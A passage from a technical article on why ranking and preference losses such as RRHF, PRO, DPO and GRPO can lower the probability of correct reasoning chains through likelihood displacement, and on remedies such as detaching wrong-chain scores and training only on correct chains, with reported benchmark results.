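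A perplexity of 1.60 corresponds to a typical token probability of 63%, and 7.81 corresponds to 13%. The pooled loss taught the model to score correct chains above wrong ones, but it also made the correct chains improbable, so the model mostly wrote something else. Its solution to the crayon problem broke down into a long run of "24 pieces / 1.50 / 1.50" that never reached an answer. Wang and colleagues show only this one example, so we can't tell how common such output was.

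The rise in perplexity doesn't closely match the loss of accuracy. RRHF raised perplexity only from 1.60 to 1.80 but cut task accuracy by nearly two thirds, while PRO raised perplexity more but lowered accuracy by only two points. So a fall in the probability of correct chains can't fully explain the damage.

The ranking also directly causes some of that fall. When eight chains have different ratings and equal scores, the ranked pooled loss gives all 28 pairs the same weight. The fifth-best chain is the better one in three pairs and the worse one in four, so the loss lowers its score. If six of the eight chains are correct, the loss lowers the scores of two correct chains. GSM8K-RANK therefore can't separate the effect of lowering wrong chains from that of lowering the weaker correct ones. Wang and colleagues say that the unconstrained loss also degrades models when chains are labeled only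 as correct or wrong, but they give no accuracy figures for that case.

Giving the ranking loss less weight reduces the damage. Wang and colleagues multiplied the RRHF loss by different weights and found that accuracy fell from 18.75% at a weight of 0.1 to 11.79% at 0.5 and 7.51% at 1. Even at the smallest weight, accuracy was below the 20.8% the model reached without any ranking loss.

### A ceiling on scores but no floor

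One cause is that no chain's score can exceed zero. The wrong chain's score therefore sets a floor for the logistic loss:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \log\left(1 + e^{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}\right) \ge \log\left(1 + e^{s_{\text{wrong}}}\right)$$

In the running example, the loss for p1 and n1 is 0.64. If the model became certain of every token in p1, the loss would still be 0.47. Reducing it further requires lowering the score of n1, which has no lower limit. Similarly, raising the scores of both correct chains to zero, their maximum, would reduce the pooled loss from 1.64 to 1.14. More than two thirds of the loss would remain until the scores of the wrong chains fell.

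The log-ratio scores in DPO also have a ceiling, at a different height for each chain:

$$\rho(c) = \log P(c) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(c) \le -\log P_{\text{ref}}(c)$$

The 50-token version of p2 has a summed log-probability of −45 under the reference model, so its log-ratio can't exceed 45. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching that limit would reduce the DPO loss on a pair from 0.69 to 0.01 without changing the wrong chain's probability. DPO therefore has much more room to reduce the loss by raising the probability of correct chains. But at the limit, the model would always write p2 word for word, and p1 would have zero probability.

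Lowering a wrong chain's score becomes easier than raising a correct chain's score long before the correct chain reaches its ceiling. A small gradient step on the logits changes a token's log-probability by the step size times the squared length of the log-probability's gradient. This squared length is at most 0.02 for a token with a probability of 90%, and at least 0.81 for one with a probability of 10%. The same step size therefore lowers the improbable token's log-probability at least 40 times as much as it raises the probable token's. The imbalance grows as correct tokens become more probable and wrong ones less probable. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of DPO's gradients that found the same tendency to prioritize lowering the dispreferred response's probability.

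When training lowers a token's probability, each other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. The most likely alternative therefore gains the most, whether or not it is correct or even makes sense as the next word.

However, the ceiling can't explain the damage from RRHF, whose hinge loss is zero once every pair is in the right order. In the running example, raising p2 from −0.9 to −0.49 would be enough, and neither wrong chain's score would have to change. RRHF still reduced Llama 7B's accuracy to 7.5%, so there must be at least one other cause.

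### Both chains can fall together

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) points out that adding the same amount to both log-probabilities in a pair leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The paper calls this likelihood underdetermination. For example, summed log-probabilities of −38 for p2 and −30 for n1 give the pair a loss of 0.26. Values of −138 and −130 give the same loss, although the model is then about 10^43 times less likely to write either chain.

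The hinge, logistic and pooled losses have the same property, because they depend only on differences between scores. PRO is an exception because of its dynamic temperature. When Wang and colleagues removed the temperature, accuracy fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and they concluded that it helps by making the downward pushes more reasonable. But removing it also makes PRO depend only on score differences, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the drop.

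Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a missing part of the DPO loss. For one pair, with $\Delta = \beta[\rho(c_{\text{correct}}) - \rho(c_{\text{wrong}})]$, their decomposition reduces to

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log 2 - \frac{\Delta}{2} + \mathrm{KL}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta)\right)$$

The KL term compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, so it penalises any difference between the two log-ratios and doesn't use the label. The middle term, by contrast, rewards a wider margin.

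If the KL term covered every pair of possible responses, it would keep the model's probabilities close to the reference model's. The term would be zero only if all the log-ratios were equal, and equal log-ratios must all be zero because each model's probabilities sum to one. Standard DPO computes this term only on the labelled pairs, so both chains in a pair can lose probability to responses outside the data without any penalty.

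The loss allows the probabilities of right and wrong chains to fall together, but this doesn't explain why they fall. Guo and colleagues suggest that forgetting is the cause. A fine-tuned model gives sensible responses far higher probabilities than meaningless text, so disturbing its parameters tends to lower those probabilities. The loss has no term that raises them again once the margin is wide.

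### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more specific cause, the similarity between the preferred and rejected responses. It uses the term likelihood displacement when the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses both fall during training. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

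Their simplest experiment used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model whether it agrees, with a single token as the answer. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred token | Dispreferred token | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
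| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | Yes, No with a leading space |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | yes, Yes with a leading space |

Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the initial fine-tuning. This experiment used one prompt and one-token answers, so neither long responses nor large datasets are necessary for the effect. Razin and colleagues got similar results without the initial fine-tuning.

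Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can favour "Yes", as an invented example shows. A language model encodes the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden vector. Each token's logit is the inner product of this hidden vector and the token's own vector. Suppose the token vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". The first number might represent negation, which "No" and "Never" share. To widen the margin between them, training moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0, 1) because the shared first number cancels out.

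| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 80% | 0 | 72% |
| Never | 10% | −1 | 3% |
| Yes | 10% | +1 | 25% |

"No" was 8 times as likely as "Never" before the step and is about 22 times as likely after it, so the loss has fallen. But "No" has become less likely, and "Yes" has gained the most probability. The example keeps the token vectors fixed, whereas training normally updates them too, which helps raise the probability of "No".

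Razin and colleagues prove a general version for a single training pair. The log-probability of the preferred token rises less, or falls more, when its vector points in a similar direction to the dispreferred token's vector, and when the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two. For longer responses, similarity between the hidden vectors matters too. The theorems identify what pulls the probability down but don't show that it always falls. They also assume infinitely small training steps and treat each hidden vector as a free parameter, whereas a real network computes all of them from shared weights.

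From the theorem on longer responses, they derive a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

$H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over all positions in the preferred and dispreferred responses. To test whether the CHES score predicts displacement, Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in a chat dataset by score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs. The probability of the preferred responses fell further in subsets with higher scores and rose in those with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement.

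Length strongly affects the CHES score because nearly all hidden vectors have positive inner products with each other. If the dispreferred response has similar content but is twice as long, $H^-$ is roughly $2H^+$ and the score is about $+\|H^+\|^2$. If it is half as long, the score is about $-\frac{1}{2}\|H^+\|^2$. This is a concern for reasoning data because wrong chains are often longer, as in Mallappa's GSM8K sample.

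The effect can make a model worse at what it is being trained to do. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the training pairs, both responses were refusals, so the loss was lowering the probability of one refusal to raise that of another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall. This supports the explanation, although using so few pairs also changes much else about the training.

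*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of related responses in other pairs, so interference can occur between pairs as well as within them. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. *DPO-Shift* (2025) measured lower average log-probabilities for both preferred and dispreferred responses on test data, so the effect extends beyond the training pairs.

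### The same effect in reinforcement learning

Correct and wrong chains for the same question are usually similar. With summed log-probabilities, the gradients cancel only on an opening that both chains share word for word. In the crayon problem, one chain contains "She has 3 boxes" and the other "Kate has 3 boxes", so the same calculation appears in slightly different contexts and its gradients don't cancel exactly. Lowering the probability of that step in the wrong chain can then lower it in the correct one too. *STRIDE* (2026) found many high-frequency tokens that correct and wrong reasoning share.

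In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of correct chains in a group and lowers that of wrong ones. They sampled eight chains per mathematics question, kept the questions that had both correct and wrong chains, and applied a single GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model for each question. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct chains became less likely on a substantial share of the questions. In two small Qwen models, the probability of many correct chains barely rose.

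Lazy likelihood displacement occurs when the log-probability of a correct response falls, or rises by less than some small amount $\epsilon$, even though the training objective has improved. This definition is broader than Razin and colleagues' because it also includes increases smaller than $\epsilon$.

When Deng, Ren and colleagues trained only on the correct chains, without lowering the scores of wrong ones, the correct chains gained more probability, several times as much on many questions. The questions with the smallest gains under GRPO had wrong chains that were nearly right, or that reached the right answer in the wrong format. One question asks how many odd primes are less than 30. The correct chain lists all nine. The wrong chain lists the primes correctly and includes the step of selecting the odd ones, but then leaves out 29 and answers eight. GRPO penalises every token in that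 chain equally, including the correct steps before the omission.

Their remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty on tokens in a wrong chain that score above a threshold. The score compares the hidden vector at each token with those in the correct chains, weighting the comparison by how similar the model's prediction errors are. In the question about primes, the selected tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". Removing the penalty on the selected tokens consistently increased the correct chains' gains, and by more than removing it from the same number of random tokens did.

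The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training set | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

NTHR scored higher on average every time, but the gains depend on very few problems. Each model answered each question once, and the average gives AIME 2024, with 30 problems, the same weight as MATH-500, with 500. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one extra AIME problem accounts for most of the 0.8-point gain. The 3B model gained 12.5 points on AMC, another small competition set, but lost 1.0 point on MATH-500 and 3.1 on the Olympiad benchmark. The evidence that NTHR reduces displacement is much stronger than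 the evidence that it improves reasoning.

Removing the downward pushes isn't clearly better either. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on correct chains gave 39.8%, 1.3 points less than ordinary GRPO, and on some questions the correct chains gained less probability than they did with the pushes. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) explains that a downward push can cut off a wrong line of reasoning at positions where the model is uncertain. Where the model is confident, the token often belongs to a sound connecting phrase such as "The answer is", and penalising it adds noise without correcting the error.

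### Collapse in search agents

The damage can build up over a long training run. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions by querying a search engine and reading the results. It tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at 3 and 7 billion parameters. With plain GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, and their reward dropped to zero.

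The collapse followed a consistent pattern. At first, the reward rose while the log-probability of correct responses stayed flat. In the run the paper describes in most detail, that log-probability then fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120. The reward kept rising during those steps, so tracking the reward alone would not have revealed the decline. After step 120, the log-probability dropped sharply and the gradients grew until training failed.

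Deng, Li and colleagues describe a death spiral in which improbable wrong responses produce large gradients, for the reason given above for improbable tokens. Because these responses resemble the correct ones, the gradients make the correct ones less likely too. The model then writes less probable text overall, so the next update does more damage. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the probability of the correct responses on more than half of the sampled questions.

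Correct and wrong responses are especially similar when the model uses search. Its first action is usually a query, and a good query can still lead to a wrong answer. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalised those good queries, and their log-probability fell faster than that of the text after the first search results. The search results add to the problem because the model didn't write them, and it assigns lower probability to its own next words after reading them.

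To test the explanation, Deng, Li and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when a correct or neutral response loses probability. With a penalty weight of 0.01, training collapsed at about step 220 instead of 200. With a weight of 0.2, it didn't collapse, and the 7B base model averaged 48.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks, against 35.0% for the best plain GRPO checkpoint from before the collapse. This supports their claim that displacement drives the collapse. But the penalty also limits how far the model can move in general, so separating the two effects would require a comparison with an equally strong general restraint.

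### When displacement is harmless

Some of the displacement in the single-token experiment was benign. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but the tokens that gained the most were other spellings of the same word, so the model still agreed with the statement.

Something similar can happen in reasoning, where one solution has a huge number of possible wordings. A 100-token chain with a score of −0.4 has a probability of about 4 × 10^−18. The model's accuracy depends on the total probability of all correct chains, and the few sampled for training contribute almost nothing to it. Training could halve the probability of every sampled correct chain and still improve accuracy if the probability moved to other correct chains.

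*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes evidence that making responses more likely doesn't necessarily improve a model and can make it worse. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. However, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to degrade mathematics and reasoning, and argues that displacement is riskier in mathematics because few responses are correct. For example, changing "She" to "Kate" leaves a solution intact, but changing 24 muffins to 200 makes it wrong.

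We can distinguish these cases by sampling new chains from the trained model and checking their answers, but not by looking at the scores of the original chains. The new samples show whether the probability has stayed on correct solutions.

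## Detaching scores from the gradient

The simplest way to avoid any damage from lowering the scores of wrong chains is to stop lowering them. Wang and colleagues did this by detaching those scores, so that only the correct chains' scores pass gradients. On Llama 7B, ranking losses that had ruined the model improved it after this change. The detached losses are very similar to ordinary fine-tuning on correct chains and give nearly the same accuracy.

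### The detached loss

With D(·) for the detach operation, the pooled loss becomes

$$L_{\text{detached}} = \log\Big[1 + \sum_{p}\sum_{n} e^{\mathrm{D}(s_n) - s_p}\Big]$$

In the running example the loss is still 1.64, and only the gradients on the wrong chains change.

| Loss | p1 | p2 | n1 | n2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled | −0.30 | −0.50 | +0.46 | +0.34 |
| Pooled, wrong scores detached | −0.30 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

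In pseudocode, for the chains of one question:

```
def detached_loss(correct, wrong):
    s_p = [mean_logprob(c) for c in correct]
    with no_gradient():
        s_n = [mean_logprob(c) for c in wrong]
    return log(1 + sum(exp(n - p) for n in s_n for p in s_p))
```

Scoring the wrong chains without gradients saves memory because the program doesn't have to keep the intermediate values for a backward pass. The program recomputes their scores at every training step, so a detached score changes as the model changes. If either list is empty, the loss is zero. The detached loss has no settings to tune.

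### Weighted training on the correct chains

The gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

$$\nabla L_{\text{detached}} = -\sum_{p} \omega_p \nabla s_p, \qquad \omega_p = \frac{\sum_n e^{s_n - s_p}}{1 + \sum_{p'}\sum_n e^{s_n - s_{p'}}}$$

This is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the correct chains, with length-normalised log-probabilities and a weight $\omega_p$ on each chain, which is 0.30 for p1 and 0.50 for p2. A correct chain gets more weight the further the wrong chains outrank it.

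The wrong chains affect only the total weight. The split between p1 and p2 depends on the correct chains' own scores, as in the original pooled loss. If both wrong chains scored 0.3 lower, the total would fall from 0.81 to 0.76. If both scored −3, it would fall to 0.28, but chains sampled from the model rarely score that low. Within a question, then, the wrong chains have little effect on what the model learns.

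The weights matter mainly because they determine how much the model learns from each question. Suppose all six chains for a question have the same score. If one is correct and five are wrong, the correct chain gets a weight of 0.83. If five are correct and one is wrong, the five correct chains share a total weight of 0.83. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would give the second question five times as much weight as the first. It would also train on questions whose chains are all correct, which the detached loss skips. The detached loss therefore shifts training towards harder questions, as long as at least one chain is correct.

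Within a question, it favours the correct chain to which the model assigns a lower probability. This should help preserve variety, but it's a bad property when the label is wrong. If p2 is the shortcut that multiplies 3 boxes by 8 pieces, it gets 62% of the push and the sound solution gets 38%.

With the wrong scores held fixed, the loss has a floor. No correct chain can score above zero, so

$$L_{\text{detached}} \ge \log\Big[1 + |P| \sum_n e^{s_n}\Big]$$

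where |P| is the number of correct chains. In the example the floor is log(1 + 2 × 1.056), or about 1.14. The original pooled loss could get below this value by pushing the wrong chains down. The detached loss has no such incentive.

At the floor, the correct chains' total weight is still 0.68, so the loss keeps pushing those chains towards certainty even after all the chains are in the right order. Supervised fine-tuning does much the same, and this loss may narrow the model's output in the same way.

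The loss is also a poor measure of progress. If a step raises the scores of both correct chains by 0.1 and those of both wrong chains by 0.15, the loss goes up from 1.64 to 1.68, even though the correct chains have become more likely.

As written, Wang and colleagues' formulas give the correct chains very little influence. The supervised loss is a sum over tokens, as in RRHF, so a 100-token reference solution would outweigh all the correct chains combined by more than 100 to 1. The gains they report would be surprising at that ratio, so their code probably averaged the supervised loss over tokens.

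### Wrong chains can still rise or fall

The wrong chains' scores can still change without the direct push. Because probabilities sum to one, training on "192 / 8" makes "192 + 8" less likely at the point where the two solutions diverge.

*Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts* (Xu and Fang, 2026) presents POPO, a method that trains only on correct responses. Xu and Fang give each complete response its own logit and prove that, apart from a term that rewards variety, the loss gradient on a wrong response's logit equals that response's probability. This gradient is positive, so training lowers the logit, an effect they describe as an implicit negative gradient.

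The formula in this proof applies to every response outside the training sample, including correct ones, so normalisation alone doesn't favour right answers over wrong ones. The push on any single response is also tiny because the probability of a whole chain is so small.

Real language models have no separate logit for each response. They share parameters, so after a small step of size $\eta$ the score of a wrong chain changes by approximately

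$$\Delta s_n \approx \eta \sum_p \omega_p \langle \nabla s_n, \nabla s_p \rangle$$

The inner product is positive when the updates that would make each chain more likely point in similar directions, so a wrong chain that resembles the correct ones will usually gain probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows a similar effect in preference training. A rejected response can become more likely even though the loss directly pushes its probability down, because the update that raises the chosen response's probability can raise the rejected one's too.

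For example, a wrong chain might have 100 tokens, one of them mistaken. Training on correct chains might cut the mistaken token's probability from 50% to 10%, lowering its log-probability by 1.6, while raising the log-probability of each other token by 0.05. The wrong chain's score would then rise by about 0.03, even though the model makes the mistake a fifth as often.

When the wrong chains' scores are detached, a small enough gradient step can't displace the correct chains as a group, although one of them can still fall while another rises. To first order, the weighted sum of the correct chains' scores changes by $\eta \|\sum_p \omega_p \nabla s_p\|^2$, which can't be negative. Under the original loss the sum can fall, because the update also subtracts the wrong chains' gradients, and those can outweigh the correct chains' own. This analysis fits the single-step experiments of Deng, Ren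 and colleagues, in which correct chains gained more probability when training left the wrong ones out.

### Detaching every lower-ranked score or only the lowest

When chains have ratings, the same chain can be the better one in one pair and the worse one in another. For example, p2 is better than n1 but worse than p1. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of detaching scores in their ranked pooled loss. The first detaches a chain's score in every pair where it is the worse chain. The second does this only for the lowest-rated chain, or chains if several tie. They expected the second to be enough because they thought the lower-rated chains would keep the scores of better ones from falling.

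The table shows the gradients for the running example, ordered p1, p2, n1, n2, along with the accuracy of Llama 7B on GSM8K after training on GSM8K-RANK.

| Scores detached | p1 | p2 | n1 | n2 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.33 | −0.31 | +0.25 | +0.39 | 7.0% |
| Only the lowest-ranked chain's | −0.33 | −0.31 | +0.25 | 0 | 12.6% |
| Every lower-ranked chain's | −0.33 | −0.40 | −0.11 | 0 | 25.7% |

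Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 20.8%, so most of the damage remained when only the lowest score was detached. This would be expected, because with eight different ratings the lowest chain is the worse one in only seven of the 28 pairs. The other 21 pairs still push a chain's score down. The lowest score is also an unreliable floor for the others, because it can still fall when training on other chains changes the shared parameters.

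When every lower-ranked score is detached, the loss raises n1's score even though its answer is wrong, because n1 is better than n2. In general, the fully detached ranking loss is supervised training on every chain except the worst. If eight chains have different ratings and equal scores, their weights from best to worst are in the ratio 7:6:5:4:3:2:1:0. If only the top two were correct, 54% of the total weight would go to wrong chains.

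Training on wrong chains didn't prevent the gain. Perhaps most candidates were correct, or the wrong ones still contained many useful steps. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the rated chains had right answers. They suspect this version did slightly worse than their other constraint because it raises nearly every score, while the other lets scores drop, but only within limits.

They applied the same detachment to RRHF and PRO, again with Llama 7B on GSM8K-RANK.

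| Loss | Accuracy, nothing detached | Accuracy, detached | Assessment accuracy, detached | Perplexity of correct chains, detached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRHF | 7.5% | 25.5% | 79.9% | 1.35 |
| PRO | 18.7% | 25.8% | 80.3% | 1.45 |
| PRO without temperature | 7.2% | 25.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Ranked pooled | 7.0% | 25.7% | not reported | not reported |

PRO's dynamic temperature adds 11.5 points without detaching but only 0.4 with it. The temperature mainly controls how hard PRO pushes chains down, so it has little effect once detaching removes those pushes.

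The four detached losses finish within half a point of one another, although they weight the chains very differently. In the running example, with only answer labels, detached RRHF gives p2 a gradient of −2 and p1 none, since p1 already outranks both wrong chains. Detached RRHF stops training on a correct chain once it outranks every wrong one, whereas the pooled loss keeps training on it. The similar results suggest that the choice of ranking loss hardly matters once the loss can only raise scores.

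Detaching also made the correct chains more likely. Their perplexity fell from 1.60 after supervised fine-tuning alone to 1.35 with detached RRHF, equivalent to a rise in typical token probability from 63% to 74%. Assessment accuracy rose from 68.7% to about 80%, so correct chains gained more than wrong ones even though no part of the loss pushed down the probability of wrong ones. Without detaching, accuracy had reached 87 to 89%.

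### The comparison with rejection-sampling fine-tuning

These results show that detaching prevents the damage, but the ranking itself may not help. A detached loss also trains the model on its own good reasoning chains, which rejection-sampling fine-tuning does without any ranking. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods using answer labels on GSM8K, AQUA-RAT and ECQA, with three training runs per result. The table gives the average accuracy across the datasets.

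| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Detached loss | Detached minus rejection sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 7B | 46.0% | 48.3% | 48.6% | +0.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 50.3% | 50.5% | +0.2 |
| Llama 13B | 49.6% | 51.8% | 51.7% | −0.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.2% | 53.8% | 54.3% | +0.5 |

For the detached loss on Llama 2 7B, this report uses an average accuracy of 50.48%, calculated from the three accuracies in the paper, instead of the paper's printed average of 50.75%.

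Rejection-sampling fine-tuning accounts for about nine tenths of the detached loss's gain over supervised fine-tuning. The rest of the gain is fairly consistent. The detached loss beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning in nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, tied in one and lost in two, both on ECQA. On GSM8K it led by 0.2 to 0.7 points. That is at most six of the 919 test questions, and for three of the four models accuracy varied by more than a point between training runs. The detached loss may have a real benefit of a few tenths of a point, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

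If the benefit is real, it may not come from better ranking, because the two methods also differ in how much weight they give hard questions, the total weight of the sampled chains, and whether they use questions with no wrong chains. A better control would still use the weights $\omega_p$ but compute them from another question's wrong chains. If accuracy stayed the same, the comparison with the question's own wrong chains would be irrelevant.

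Wang and colleagues argue that rejection-sampling fine-tuning itself corrects the model's scores by raising those of many correct chains. This is plausible, but they don't report the assessment accuracy of models fine-tuned this way. If that accuracy also rose to about 80%, the ranking loss would be unnecessary even for improving the ranking.

The ratings in GSM8K-RANK didn't clearly improve accuracy. Llama 7B reached 25.1% with rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 25.7% with the fully detached ranked loss, a difference of about five questions.

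When Llama 7B was trained on all three datasets at once, the detached loss raised its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam outside the training data, from 37.5% to 39.3%. This test didn't include a comparison with rejection sampling, so it shows only that the extra training carries over to other subjects.

### Learning only from correct chains in newer models

Nobody seems to have retested the detached pooled loss on newer models, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 test its underlying idea. They compare training on correct chains alone with training that also makes wrong ones less likely. Most sample new chains throughout training instead of once at the start.

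Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, used RAFT, which repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning with fresh chains in each round. They drew four chains per question for 1,024 questions at a time and trained on the correct chains. RAFT++, an improved version, limits how far a single batch can move the model. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained smaller models on 1,800 GSM8K questions with a version of GRPO that ignores every response with below-average reward.

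| Model and test | Before | Positive samples only | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three mathematics benchmarks | 23.6% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, three mathematics benchmarks | 13.1% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 61.1% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 37.9% | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 41.5% | 35.6% | 50.9% |

The first two rows are from Xiong and colleagues and use RAFT++. Training on positive samples alone achieved most or nearly all of GRPO's gain in every model except the smallest. Plain RAFT reached 52.3% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Limiting the size of the updates added 3.8 points, and also training on incorrect chains added another 0.2.

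Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential, but their evidence comes mostly from the 0.5-billion-parameter model. Their reward, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for following the required format, may have contributed to that model's decline under positive-only training. When all eight responses to a question are wrong, the well-formatted ones score above average, and the positive-only version trains on them. This problem should be worst in the weakest model, which most often gets all eight wrong. Their version of RAFT, which always trains on the highest-reward response even if it is wrong, fell further, to 14.1%.

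The more general weakness of positive-only training is that the model's outputs become less varied. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds and fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are, dropped much faster than GRPO's, and a model that keeps writing the same solutions has little new to learn from. When they loosened the limit on how much a token's probability can rise in one update, entropy held up better and later results improved.

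*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that entropy and response length fell when models were trained only on correct chains. The effect on accuracy depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved, though less than when it was trained on both correct and incorrect chains, and a distilled DeepSeek model got worse. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess the answer directly instead of reasoning step by step. Its reward dropped sharply at first but later recovered, so the change could not be detected from the reward at the end of training.

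Training only on wrong chains kept entropy high, but Qwen3-8B-Base eventually produced garbled text. When Tang and colleagues varied the balance on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, they got the best validation results by giving correct chains half the weight of wrong ones. This is hard to reconcile with the Llama experiments, where even a small weight on RRHF's downward pushes reduced accuracy. However, the newer method limits each update and keeps sampling fresh chains, so it doesn't keep pushing down the probability of the same text for several epochs.

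*RIFT* makes a stronger claim for using wrong chains without fresh sampling. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled eight chains per question once, as in the Llama experiments, and compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a loss that also penalises wrong chains:

$$L_{\text{RIFT}} = -\sum_{p} \log P(p) + 0.2 \sum_{n} P(n)$$

The penalty can't fall without limit because it applies to the probability itself, not its logarithm. RIFT's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 1.8 to 11.4 points higher across three Qwen models and two training sets.

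But the penalty as written is almost zero. Its gradient with respect to a chain's log-probability is 0.2 times the chain's probability. For a 100-token chain scoring −0.4, that gradient is below 10^−18. The formula is therefore practically identical to rejection-sampling fine-tuning and can't explain a difference of 11 points. The code may apply the penalty to each token separately, which could explain the difference. The learning rate is another possible cause, since Liu, Liu and colleagues used a rate five times higher for rejection-sampling fine-tuning than for RIFT.

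Xu and Fang report the opposite result, with POPO ahead of GRPO. On AIME 2025, a Qwen mathematics model with seven billion parameters scored 36.7% with POPO and 30.0% with GRPO, a difference of two problems out of 30. Unlike the detached loss, POPO weights each correct chain in proportion to its probability. If p1 has a summed log-probability of −40 and p2 has −45, POPO gives p1 over 99% of the weight, whereas the detached loss gives it 38%. POPO relies on a separate term that rewards variety to counteract this concentration.

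*Follow the Winners* applies the same principle to agents, which can't always restart a task from the same state to collect several attempts. De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) store past attempts at many tasks, repeatedly draw a small batch from the store and train only on the best attempts in each batch. When the method keeps three of every six drawn, it almost always keeps a drawn attempt that is among the best in the store, but keeps one that is worse than 90% of the store less than 1% of the time. The ranking determines which attempts the model imitates, and the loss doesn't directly lower the probability of the others. The method matched GRPO and PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and matched published results for a search agent.

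Developers also combine the two approaches. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world tasks, places rejection-sampling fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage generates up to four reasoning chains per question, and a second language model rejects incoherent chains and shortcuts. The developers then train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the remaining chains.

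### When correct chains aren't enough

Any method that learns only from correct chains must first sample some. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that on very difficult questions the model's probability is concentrated on wrong reasoning, so getting one usable chain may take many samples. At a success rate of 1%, it takes 100 samples on average.

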